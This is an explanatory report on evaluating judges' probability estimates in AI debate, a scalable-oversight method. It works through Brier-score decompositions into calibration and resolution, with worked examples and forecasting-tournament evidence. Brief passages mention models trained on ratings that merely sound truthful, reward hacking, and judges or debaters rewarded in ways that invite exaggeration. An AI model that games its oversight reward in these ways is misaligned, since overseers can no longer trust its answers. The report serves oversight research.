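# Calibration and Resolution in Judging Probability Estimates for AI Debate

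## Debate, judges and the Brier score

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to check directly. Two models argue about an answer, a judge decides between them, and the models learn from that decision as their reward. Some judges give only a verdict, while others estimate the probability that a claim is true. These estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. They have good resolution if they separate true claims from false ones. A judge can have either quality without the other, and the Brier score, a common measure of probability estimates, combines both in a single number.

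### Two debaters and a judge

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. When the raters can't tell good answers from bad ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time.

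Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game between two agents. Each agent answers a question, and the two then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and training on wins and losses should produce honest models. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

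"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to list the merits of both places, because each debater has a motive to raise the point that would change the verdict. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

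Later studies vary the rules. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater defends an assigned statement over three rounds and may not concede. The judge can also be a model. Irving and colleagues already suggested training one to predict human verdicts, since human time is expensive, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback; 2026) uses a model as judge. That judge decides whether Alice's original answer to a question is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

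### Breaking an argument into subclaims

A long argument can be too hard for a judge to evaluate even when every step in it is simple. Debate is therefore usually recursive. As Buhl and colleagues describe it, the debaters move from the main question to a disputed subclaim, then to a disputed part of that subclaim, and the human judge decides only the last and smallest subclaim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a large software change. A second model, the reviewer, claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first model traces the function through that input, and the reviewer disputes one step, a library call. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version. A person can quickly check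 which version the system runs without understanding the rest of the code.

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical example in which every step is exact. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes lie below some large number. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob names a wrong quarter, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of about a million, twenty halvings are enough (author's own arithmetic).

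Most questions do not divide so neatly. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a recursive decomposition needs a tree of sub-problems and a rule that gives the right answer to a problem once the answers to its parts are right. The simplest rule is that a claim holds if all its subclaims hold. A rule for social science might be that a claim is true if most published papers in the area support it. People must be able to check the rule, or a debater could win by proposing a bad one. Debate follows only one branch at each step to save work. With five subclaims at each step and six steps, the full tree ends in 15,625 small questions, while a single path ends in one (author's own arithmetic).

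This saving makes the outcome depend on very few judgments. If the judge gets the last subclaim wrong, the wrong debater gets the reward for the whole argument. Buhl and colleagues list "good human input" among the assumptions of their safety argument, meaning that human answers must reward correct claims reliably enough over the range of questions people actually have to judge. The form of the judge's answer determines what "reliable" means and how reliable is enough.

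### Why a judge might state a probability

In Irving and colleagues' complexity-theoretic model of debate, the judge is a procedure that returns one bit, true or false. People who judge real debates are often unsure, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a judge who is 51% confident from one who is 99% confident.

In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, nineteen people served as debaters and judges on questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. At every turn, the judge divided 100% between the two answers, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty for another round. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. A final split of 70 to 30 gave one debater about −0.51 and the other about −1.74 (author's own arithmetic).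 The debaters were people, or a model that nobody was training. If models were being trained, the judge's probability would itself be the reward, and any error in it would directly affect what the models learn.

They asked for probabilities because some debates will end with arguments too complex for the judge to follow. In such a case, a judge who must choose a side will sometimes give the wrong side the full reward, while a judge who can say 55% does little damage. Michael and colleagues add that this safeguard depends on the judge's calibration, because it fails if a confused judge still says 95%.

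The judge's report is the probability that the judge states. It differs from a probability that a debater states during the debate. In prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater breaks the argument into subclaims and the other assigns a probability to each. The second debater chooses those probabilities to try to win, whereas the judge has no side to defend.

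### Scoring a set of reports

The problem of grading probabilities arose in weather forecasting long before AI debate. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters facing a fixed grading scheme could "hedge" by forecasting what would score well instead of what they thought would happen. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to hedge.

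The Brier score is the mean squared difference between reports and outcomes, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. In symbols, for n claims with reports p and outcomes y:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and the minimum is 0. Suppose a judge reports probabilities for five subclaims about the software change, and someone later establishes which are true (the example and arithmetic are the author's own).

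| Subclaim | Report | Outcome | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function accepts empty input | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| The documentation is current | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| A test covers the changed line | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| The library versions match | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| The loop skips an entry | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.86, so the Brier score, their mean over the five subclaims, is 0.172. A judge who answered fifty percent every time would have scored 0.25. Most of the 0.86 comes from the two subclaims on which the judge favored the wrong answer. Squaring makes a confident mistake add far more to the score than a hesitant one.

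Brier's formula adds the squared errors for "true" and "false", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as those used here. The ten rain forecasts in his paper score 0.19 on his scale and 0.095 on this one. His range is still used where there are more than two possible outcomes, for instance in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), so anyone comparing two published scores needs to check their scales first.

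A scoring rule is proper if reporting the probability one believes gives an expected score at least as good as any other report would. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls the rule strictly proper if every other report does worse, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the Brier score is strictly proper. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows that a report that misses the true probability by some amount worsens the expected score by the square of that amount. A judge who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21, while one who believes 70% and reports 90% expects 0.25 (author's own arithmetic). The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues gave their judges is also strictly proper. These rules give judges a reason to report their beliefs honestly,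 but they don't make those beliefs accurate.

### Calibration and resolution

A judge is calibrated if 70% of the claims the judge gives a 70% probability are true, and likewise for every other probability the judge uses. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days when she forecasts 20%, and so on. We cannot tell from a single day whether she is calibrated, because it either rains or it does not.

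Resolution is how much the frequency of true claims differs between report values. If a greengrocer sorts melons into two crates by tapping them, and nine in ten melons in the left crate turn out ripe but only two in ten in the right, his sorting has high resolution. This would be true even if he had labelled the crates "60% ripe" and "40% ripe". Those labels would be badly calibrated, but a customer who knew his habits could correct them. If he had filled both crates at random, no relabelling would help the customer choose between them. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group under the World Meteorological Organization, says that even wrong weather forecasts have resolution if they separate one type of outcome from another.

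Brier tabulated 85 real rain forecasts. When the forecaster put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When he put it at 80% or more, it rained half the time. The forecasts clearly separated wetter occasions from drier ones, but the high probabilities were much too high, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale. Brier also warned that forecasts can agree well with observed frequencies without being useful, since a forecaster can achieve that agreement while hardly ever giving a probability near 0 or 100%.

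### Words that mislead

Meteorologists use "reliability" in two opposite senses. The Joint Working Group defines it as agreement between forecast probability and observed frequency, so higher reliability is better. It also uses the word for one of the three terms in the decomposition of the Brier score. That term measures departure from agreement, so zero is perfect and larger values are worse. "Miscalibration" is a less confusing name for the term.

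Machine-learning papers often treat the whole Brier score as a measure of calibration. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a score of 0 as perfect calibration, but adds that the score also incorporates accuracy. Hoessly lists the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration among common misconceptions. In his simulations, which used models fitted to health-survey data, a predictor given every person's exact probability of smoking had a median score of 0.168, while one that overstated every person's risk of osteoporosis by ten percentage points scored 0.064. The second predictor did better only because osteoporosis is rare in the data (7% of people, against 26.3% who smoke) and it is easier to get a low Brier score on rare events.

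Some research on debate also treats a lower Brier score as evidence of better calibration. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a session with a single AI advisor who argued for one side. The Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after single-advisor sessions, which they interpreted as better calibration. They may be right, but we can't tell from the score alone, because judges also answered correctly more often after debates (70.1% against 60.0%). Two judges with those accuracies, each stating confidence equal to their accuracy on every question, would both be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.21 and 0.24 (author's own arithmetic, comparing confidence with whether the answer was right).

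That example is ambiguous in one more way. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges answered true or false and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. This rating is an answer confidence, the probability that the judge's own answer is right. A judge who instead reports how likely the claim is to be true gives a claim probability. A judge who thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true will answer "false" with 80% confidence, so readers need to know which of the two numbers a study scored.

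The first question for debate is whether the judge's reports need to match the frequencies, separate true claims from false ones, or do both to some degree. The second is how to measure each property from few judgments. Michael and colleagues collected data from February to August 2023 and ended with 154 debates between human debaters. A study of that size leaves only a handful of judgments at many report values.

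## How the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Two judges can both score 0.20 on the same hundred claims for different reasons. One sorts the claims well but puts exaggerated or timid numbers on them, while the other sorts them less well and states numbers that match the frequencies. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated such cases by dividing the score into three terms. With REL for miscalibration, RES for resolution and UNC for uncertainty, the result is:

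Brier score = REL − RES + UNC

Murphy's derivation was long. Siegert (2016) gives a much simpler one in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, and the steps below need only school algebra.

### Grouping the claims by report

To split the Brier score, we first group the claims by the judge's report, so all the claims at 0.8 go into one group and all those at 0.2 into another. For each group k, pₖ is the report, fₖ is the fraction of the group's claims that are true, and wₖ is the group's share of all the claims. The base rate is b.

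Take one group. Each true claim in it has a squared error of (1 − pₖ)², and each false claim has a squared error of pₖ². A fraction fₖ of the claims are true, so the mean squared error in the group is

fₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)pₖ² = pₖ² − 2fₖpₖ + fₖ

Adding and subtracting fₖ² turns the right-hand side into

(pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ)

The term (pₖ − fₖ)² is zero when the report equals the frequency. The term fₖ(1 − fₖ) does not depend on the report and arises because the group mixes true claims with false ones. If 80% of a group's claims are true, the judge's average loss per claim in that group is at least 0.16, whatever probability the judge reports.

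Now average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the claims:

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)

The sum on the left is REL. According to *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), Sanders had reached this two-part form by 1963 and called the sum on the right "resolution", although a forecaster wants it to be small. Murphy then divided that sum into a part that the events determine and a part that depends on the forecaster.

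The group frequencies, weighted by size, average out to the base rate, so Σ wₖfₖ = b. The sum on the right is therefore b − Σ wₖfₖ². The spread of the frequencies around the base rate is Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)², which multiplies out to Σ wₖfₖ² − b². Substituting for Σ wₖfₖ² gives

Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ) = b(1 − b) − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)²

which is UNC − RES. The three terms are then:

REL = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)²

RES = Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)²

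UNC = b(1 − b)

Forecasters often plot the frequencies against the reports. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, where frequency equals report. Siegert points out that REL is the weighted squared distance of the points from the diagonal, and RES is their weighted squared distance from a horizontal line at the base rate.

UNC depends only on the claims, and it is largest, at 0.25, when half of them are true. Anyone comparing judges who worked on different claims has to subtract it from their Brier scores first. Yates gives the example of two diagnosticians. The first had a Brier score of 0.13, and 10% of their patients had the disease. The second had a worse score, 0.23, but 45% of their patients had the disease. Subtracting UNC leaves +0.04 for the first and −0.0175 for the second, so the first did worse than someone who gave every patient a 10% chance of having the disease.

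The grouping works only if the judge uses the same values repeatedly. In the earlier table of five subclaims, every report was different, so each group would hold a single claim with a frequency of 0 or 1. RES would equal UNC, its maximum, for any judge who never repeated a number. Researchers usually avoid this by rounding reports into bins, which introduces other errors.

### Five judges and one hundred claims

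Suppose five judges estimate the probability that each of 100 claims is true, and half of the claims are true. Judge A gives every claim a probability of 0.5. The other four judges sort the claims into the same two groups of 50, one with 40 true claims and the other with 10. These four differ only in the probabilities they assign to the claims in each group. The example and all arithmetic on these judges are original to this report.

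| Judge | Report on the 80% half | Report on the 20% half | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.196 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

RES is 0.09 for B, C, D and E because both halves lie 0.3 away from the base rate, and 0.3² is 0.09.

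Judge A is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which claims to believe. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain "well-calibrated but clearly useless". Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, notes more generally that testing only calibration does not measure how much information the forecasts contain.

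A is also calibrated only because half the claims happened to be true. Yates shows that a forecaster who always gives the same number c has a Brier score of UNC + (c − b)². If only 30 of the 100 claims were true, A would have a REL of 0.04 and would do worse than a judge who always said 0.3. Finding the right constant can take knowledge. In Yates's example of loan defaults, a banker would know roughly what share of borrowers default, and most other people would not. In many debate experiments, however, anyone who knows the design knows the constant. If one of two answers is right and the order is random, "the first answer is right" is true half the time, so a judge who always says 50% will be calibrated without reading the debate. Good calibration in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the judge understood anything.

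C is overconfident and D is underconfident, but they get almost the same score. REL doesn't show which way a judge errs, because it squares the differences, but the individual groups do.

E's score of 0.52 is more than twice A's, yet E has exactly as much resolution as B. The formula for RES uses only the frequencies in the groups, so it makes no difference that E's labels are the wrong way round. Yates remarks that one could calculate RES even if the forecaster used words or symbols instead of numbers. He imagines a stock analyst whose "20% chance of a rise" always precedes a rise and whose "70%" never does. An investor who knew this could make a fortune by trading against the forecasts, while one who took them at face value would lose money. RES measures what somebody with access to the judge's past record could get out of the reports, not how well somebody would do by believing them.

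If two judges have the same Brier score on the same claims, neither can be better on both calibration and resolution, as Merkle and Hartman (2018) note in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. UNC is the same for both judges, so if one judge has a higher RES, that judge's REL must also be higher, and therefore worse, by the same amount.

### What recalibration can repair

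Recalibration replaces each report with the frequency of true claims among those given that report. C's 0.99 becomes 0.8 and C's 0.01 becomes 0.2. D's and E's reports also become 0.8 and 0.2, so C, D and E all get B's score of 0.16. A's reports stay at 0.5.

This gives the decomposition a more concrete meaning. Siegert considers three sets of reports on the same claims: the original ones, the recalibrated ones, and a set in which every report is the base rate. Each set has its own Brier score, and the terms are differences between the scores:

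REL = original score − recalibrated score

RES = base-rate score − recalibrated score

UNC = base-rate score

For judge C, REL is 0.196 − 0.16 = 0.036, and RES is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. REL is how much relabelling alone would improve the score, and RES is how much better the relabelled reports score than base-rate reports. The equations follow from Murphy's result, because recalibrated reports have a REL of zero and an unchanged RES, so they score UNC − RES, and base-rate reports score UNC.

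Recalibration can't add resolution. A recalibration rule can use only the report, so it must treat all claims with the same report alike. If 40 true claims and 10 false ones all have a report of 0.99, no rule can pick out the false ones. A rule can merge groups, but merging two groups with different frequencies of true claims lowers RES. DeGroot and Fienberg also allow rules that use chance, such as changing a forecast of 0.9 to 0.7 on the toss of a coin. Even then, the best rule replaces each report with the frequency of true claims among those given that report, which removes the miscalibration and leaves the rest of the score unchanged.

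A real example resembles judge C. Merkle and Hartman analyzed four forecasting systems that answered 76 questions in a geopolitical tournament run for IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. They used Brier's original scale, which runs to 2, and many questions had more than two possible answers. System 1 had the highest resolution, 0.607, but also the highest miscalibration, 0.198, and it finished last with a score of 0.353. System 2 won with 0.320, although its resolution was slightly lower at 0.597. With perfect recalibration in hindsight, System 1 would have come first, at about 0.162 against 0.172 (author's own arithmetic). That narrow lead might not last on new questions. Still, someone planning to recalibrate a system would have had reason to choose System 1 over System 2, which was the better one to use as it stood.

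Training people seems to have the same limit. Yates discusses an experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback on their calibration and resolution as they answered factual questions. Calibration generally improved, but resolution stayed about the same. The evidence is not conclusive, because the participants were apparently told little or nothing about what resolution meant. Still, Yates argues that feedback on numbers is unlikely to be enough to improve resolution, because people would need different information or a different way of using it.

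Recalibration also requires somebody to establish which of the old claims are true, because the frequencies can't be calculated otherwise. A correction learned from those claims works on new ones only if the judge is miscalibrated in the same way on both.

There is also no single right way to estimate the split. Siegert took 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. The original forecasts scored 0.139. Recalibrating them by the frequencies in five bins lowered the score to 0.116, while recalibrating them with a smooth curve lowered it only to 0.128. For the same forecasts and outcomes, REL was therefore about 0.022 with the bins and 0.010 with the curve, and RES was 0.125 with the bins and 0.113 with the curve.

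The benchmark can also be chosen. Siegert suggests comparing forecasts with whatever one would have used without them, which may be better than the base rate. When he scored forecasts of the summer temperature itself, using a related score for continuous quantities, RES fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees after he replaced the long-run record with a prediction based on the previous summer as the benchmark. In a debate experiment, the benchmark could be the judge's own estimate before the debate. The difference between the scores would then measure how much the debate improved the judge's estimate.

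### Yates's slope

Yates proposed another measure of how well a forecaster separates true claims from false ones, which this report calls the slope. It is the mean report on true claims minus the mean report on false claims. A judge who always reports 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones has a slope of 1, and a judge who always gives the same report has a slope of 0. The name comes from a graph with outcomes (0 or 1) on the horizontal axis and reports on the vertical axis, where the slope is the steepness of the line through the two means. A calibration curve has reports on the horizontal axis, so its steepness is a different quantity.

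Judge B said 0.8 for 40 of the 50 true claims and 0.2 for the other ten, so B's mean report is 0.68 on true claims. It is 0.32 on false claims, so the slope is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. B's RES/UNC is 0.09/0.25, also 0.36. The slope equals RES/UNC for every calibrated judge, as one can derive from Yates's equations or prove directly (author's own derivation).

If the judge is calibrated, every pₖ equals fₖ. Write M for Σ wₖfₖ². Group k contains a share wₖfₖ of all claims that are both in the group and true, and true claims make up a share b of the total. The mean report on true claims is therefore

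Σ wₖfₖ × fₖ / b = M/b

Likewise, the mean report on false claims is

Σ wₖ(1 − fₖ) × fₖ / (1 − b) = (b − M)/(1 − b)

Subtracting, and putting both fractions over b(1 − b), gives

slope = [M(1 − b) − b(b − M)] / [b(1 − b)] = (M − b²) / [b(1 − b)]

The derivation of Murphy's formula already showed that M − b² is RES, and b(1 − b) is UNC. So for a calibrated judge

slope = RES/UNC

In other words, a calibrated judge's slope is the share of the uncertainty that the judge's sorting removes.

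RES/UNC and the slope can differ when a judge is not calibrated. RES/UNC is 0.36 for all four judges who sort the claims, but their slopes are 0.36 for B, 0.588 for C, 0.12 for D and −0.36 for E. The negative slope shows that E's labels are reversed. However, the slope also ranks C above B, although C has no information that B lacks. If C gave probabilities of 1 and 0, its slope would rise to 0.6. A judge rewarded according to the slope would therefore have a reason to exaggerate, which also matters when a slope is part of a debater's reward.

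Equality does not prove calibration either. If B added 0.1 to every report, giving 0.9 and 0.3, both means would rise by 0.1 and the slope would stay at 0.36, but REL would be 0.01.

Yates's own decomposition of the Brier score includes what the slope leaves out:

Brier score = UNC + variance of the reports + (mean report − b)² − 2 × slope × UNC

For C this is 0.25 + 0.240 + 0 − 0.294, or 0.196. The steeper slope lowers C's score, but the wider spread of the reports raises it by more. The formula requires no grouping, so it also works when every report is different.

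To try it out, Yates asked 38 people at two Michigan universities to forecast 20 college basketball games. The home team won 13 of them, so UNC was 0.2275. Only nine people scored better than that, and fifteen scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time. The average slope was 0.074. The best forecaster's slope was 0.28, and the worst forecaster's was slightly negative.

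The participants also rated how much they knew about the teams in each game. When they felt they knew little, they tended to give probabilities near 50%, as Michael and colleagues hope a judge who can't follow a debate will do. But the ratings were almost unrelated to the quality of the forecasts (the average correlation was −0.007), so the participants were not more cautious when caution was needed. They were amateurs predicting sport, and Yates thought that professionals might be better at recognizing when they had useful information.

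### Claim probability and answer confidence

The decomposition depends on whether the researcher scores the probability that the claim is true (claim probability) or that the judge's own answer is right (answer confidence).

The Brier score is the same in both cases. For an answer of "true", neither the report nor the outcome changes. For an answer of "false", the report p becomes 1 − p and the outcome y becomes 1 − y, so the difference p − y changes sign but its square stays the same.

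The components, however, differ. Judge B answers "true" for half of the 100 claims and "false" for the other half, always with 80% confidence, and 80 of the answers are right.

| Judge B | Base rate | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim probability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Answer confidence | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

B's resolution is now zero, because all 100 answers have the same confidence and it therefore can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. B's ability to tell true claims from false ones now appears in UNC, which has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16 because B is right more often than not. With answer confidence, UNC depends on the judge's accuracy and is no longer a fixed property of the claims.

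RES for answer confidence measures whether judges know when they are right. Yates doubts how well anyone can do this on factual questions, since someone who could perfectly distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones would seem to need the correct answers already. The measure is still useful if, for example, a laboratory wants to discard the verdicts a judge is unsure of, but it doesn't measure how well the judge separates true claims from false ones.

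The distinction helps interpret the Brier scores that Rahman and colleagues reported for debates and single-advisor sessions. If those scores compare confidence with whether the answer was right, UNC was about 0.210 after debates and 0.240 after single-advisor sessions, because judges were right more often after debates. Subtracting UNC from the scores leaves REL − RES, which is about 0.021 for debates and 0.095 for single-advisor sessions (author's own arithmetic). Accuracy therefore accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.104 gap between the scores. The rest must come from better calibration, better resolution or both, but we can't tell which from the published averages.

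A similar problem arises whenever the options have no natural order. Merkle and Hartman faced it in the forecasting tournament, where "option A" might be a candidate's victory in one question and a fall in share prices in the next. Reordering the options changes the base rates, and therefore the components, but does not change the Brier score. They reordered the options at random many times and averaged the results. With two options per question, the base rate then tends towards one half. In a debate, "the first answer is right" is an equally arbitrary choice of event, so a study that reports resolution without naming the event has not fully defined what it measured.

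### When one judge's reports contain another's

RES gives every judge a number, but we can also compare what two judges know without choosing a score. DeGroot and Fienberg call one forecaster sufficient for another if the first's reports, combined with some random device, can imitate the second's. The imitation must give each report as often as the second forecaster does, both among the true claims and among the false ones.

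B is sufficient for A, since anyone who has B's reports can ignore them and say 0.5. B is also sufficient for C, D and E, who use the same groups under other labels, and each of them is sufficient for B. Imitation can also involve chance. Suppose a calibrated judge F reports 0.7 for half the claims and 0.3 for the rest. Somebody with B's reports can imitate F by rolling a die for each claim, changing 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.3 on a one to five, and 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7 on a six. Of the claims that end up at 0.7, five-sixths come from the group B put at 0.8 and one-sixth from the group B put at 0.2, so the share that are true is 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7.

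*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that a sufficient forecaster always has at least as much resolution as the forecaster it can imitate. For the Brier score, their RES values differ by the mean squared distance between their recalibrated reports. In the imitation of F, the recalibrated reports move by 0.1 on five-sixths of the claims and by 0.5 on the other sixth. The mean of the squares is 0.05, which matches the drop in RES from 0.09 to 0.04 (author's own arithmetic).

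The theorem applies only to resolution, not to the whole score. E is sufficient for A but has a far worse Brier score, because E's miscalibration outweighs its extra information. Bröcker warns that miscalibrated forecasters cannot be ranked in general, even when one is sufficient for the other. He does prove that the recalibrated version of a forecaster has the best expected score of any forecast that can be constructed from that forecaster's reports.

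A laboratory that averages the reports of several calibrated judges can't assume that the average is calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg consider a forecaster who is always right, with reports of 0 and 1, and another who always gives the base rate. Both are calibrated, but their average is not. With a base rate of one half, it would be 0.75 for events that always happen and 0.25 for events that never do. The average of A's and B's reports, 0.65 and 0.35, is also miscalibrated, but less so, with a REL of 0.0225. Choosing one of the two reports at random for each claim would keep the calibration, but it would do no better than using B alone.

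### Other proper scores

DeGroot and Fienberg proved that any proper score for true-or-false events, not just the Brier score, splits into a calibration part and a part that measures information. Bröcker extended the result to events with any finite number of outcomes, and Pohle has since extended it to other kinds of forecast, such as predictions of an average.

The general version replaces the squared distance with a divergence, which is the extra loss expected from reporting one probability when another is correct. REL is the average divergence of the reports from the group frequencies, and RES is the average divergence of the base rate from the group frequencies. UNC is the expected score of someone who always reports the base rate. For the Brier score, the divergence between p and f is (p − f)², so the three terms are the same as Murphy's.

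The logarithmic score shows how much the choice can matter. The table uses the version that Michael and colleagues gave their judges, with the sign reversed so that lower is better.

| Judge | REL | RES | UNC | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.28 | 1 | 1.34 | 0.196 |
| D | 0.13 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
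| E | 1.20 | 0.28 | 1 | 1.92 | 0.52 |

C is slightly ahead of D on the Brier score, but on the logarithmic score C is far behind D and even behind A, who knows nothing. This is because C put 99% on the wrong side of 20 claims, each of which receives a penalty of about 6.6. If C had said 100% on even one of them, the logarithmic score would have been infinite. Yates prefers the Brier score for this reason, though a laboratory worried about confident errors might prefer the logarithmic score because it penalizes them so heavily.

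Two perfectly calibrated judges can also rank differently under different scores, so which has more "resolution" depends on the score. A hypothetical judge G recognizes 25 of the true claims with certainty and gives the remaining 75 claims a probability of one third, which is correct, since 25 of them are true. G's Brier score is 0.167, slightly worse than B's 0.16, but G's logarithmic score is 0.69, slightly better than B's 0.72 (author's own arithmetic). Neither judge is sufficient for the other, because a sufficient and calibrated judge would do at least as well on every proper score. B has some information about every claim, while G has complete information about a quarter of them and little about the rest.

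## What long forecasting records show about the two components

Weather forecasters and participants in geopolitical tournaments have given many thousands of probability estimates that researchers could later compare with what happened. Their records help show whether good calibration and good resolution go together, and which of the two improves with training or teamwork.

### Weather forecasters

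The rain forecasts that Brier tabulated in 1950 were much too high at the top of the scale, but later American forecasters did better. Murphy and Winkler's *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973) describes three experiments in US National Weather Service offices. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), they reviewed both experiments and everyday forecasts and reached a conclusion about calibration, though not resolution, that forecasters could state such probabilities "in a reliable manner".

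Weather forecasters get quick, unambiguous feedback on whether they were right. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) notes that earlier studies also found good calibration among expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who get the same kind of feedback.

### Training and teamwork in a geopolitical tournament

The Good Judgment Project was one of five university-based teams in the IARPA tournament from which Merkle and Hartman drew their data. Its researchers studied over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). For example, volunteers forecast whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012.

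The 2014 paper reports calibration and resolution separately for the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. In the more effective version of the training, forecasters learned to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to beware of overconfidence. After the first year, the 60 best performers joined five elite teams and became known as "superforecasters".

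Training, teamwork and elite teams were all associated with better calibration and better resolution, but to different degrees. How much of the variation between people each accounts for, setting aside the other treatments, can be calculated from the published test statistics (author's own arithmetic).

| Comparison | Variation in calibration | Variation in resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Training, year 1 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
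| Training, year 2 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Teams against people working alone, year 2 | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| Superforecasters against trained people in ordinary teams, year 2 | 29% | 5.5% |

Good Judgment's training accounts for about five times as much of the variation in resolution as in calibration, and its teamwork for nearly nine times as much. In the experiment that Yates discussed, by contrast, feedback improved calibration but left resolution about the same. Benson and Önkal's *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* reports a later experiment in which people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and feedback on calibration again improved calibration. That kind of feedback only tells people how their probabilities compared with how often the events happened. The Good Judgment training told people where to look for evidence, and team members shared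 news articles and discussed their reasons. Yates had expected that improving resolution would need changes of this sort.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, studied the training over four years and found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 12%. They attribute the gains in both components to reduced overconfidence, but that can't be the whole explanation, because pulling every reported probability towards 50% by the same rule adds no resolution. The advice to consider similar past events is a more likely cause. In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported which of ten principles they had used, and this was the only one associated with significantly better scores. But they chose when to use it, so the link may not be causal.

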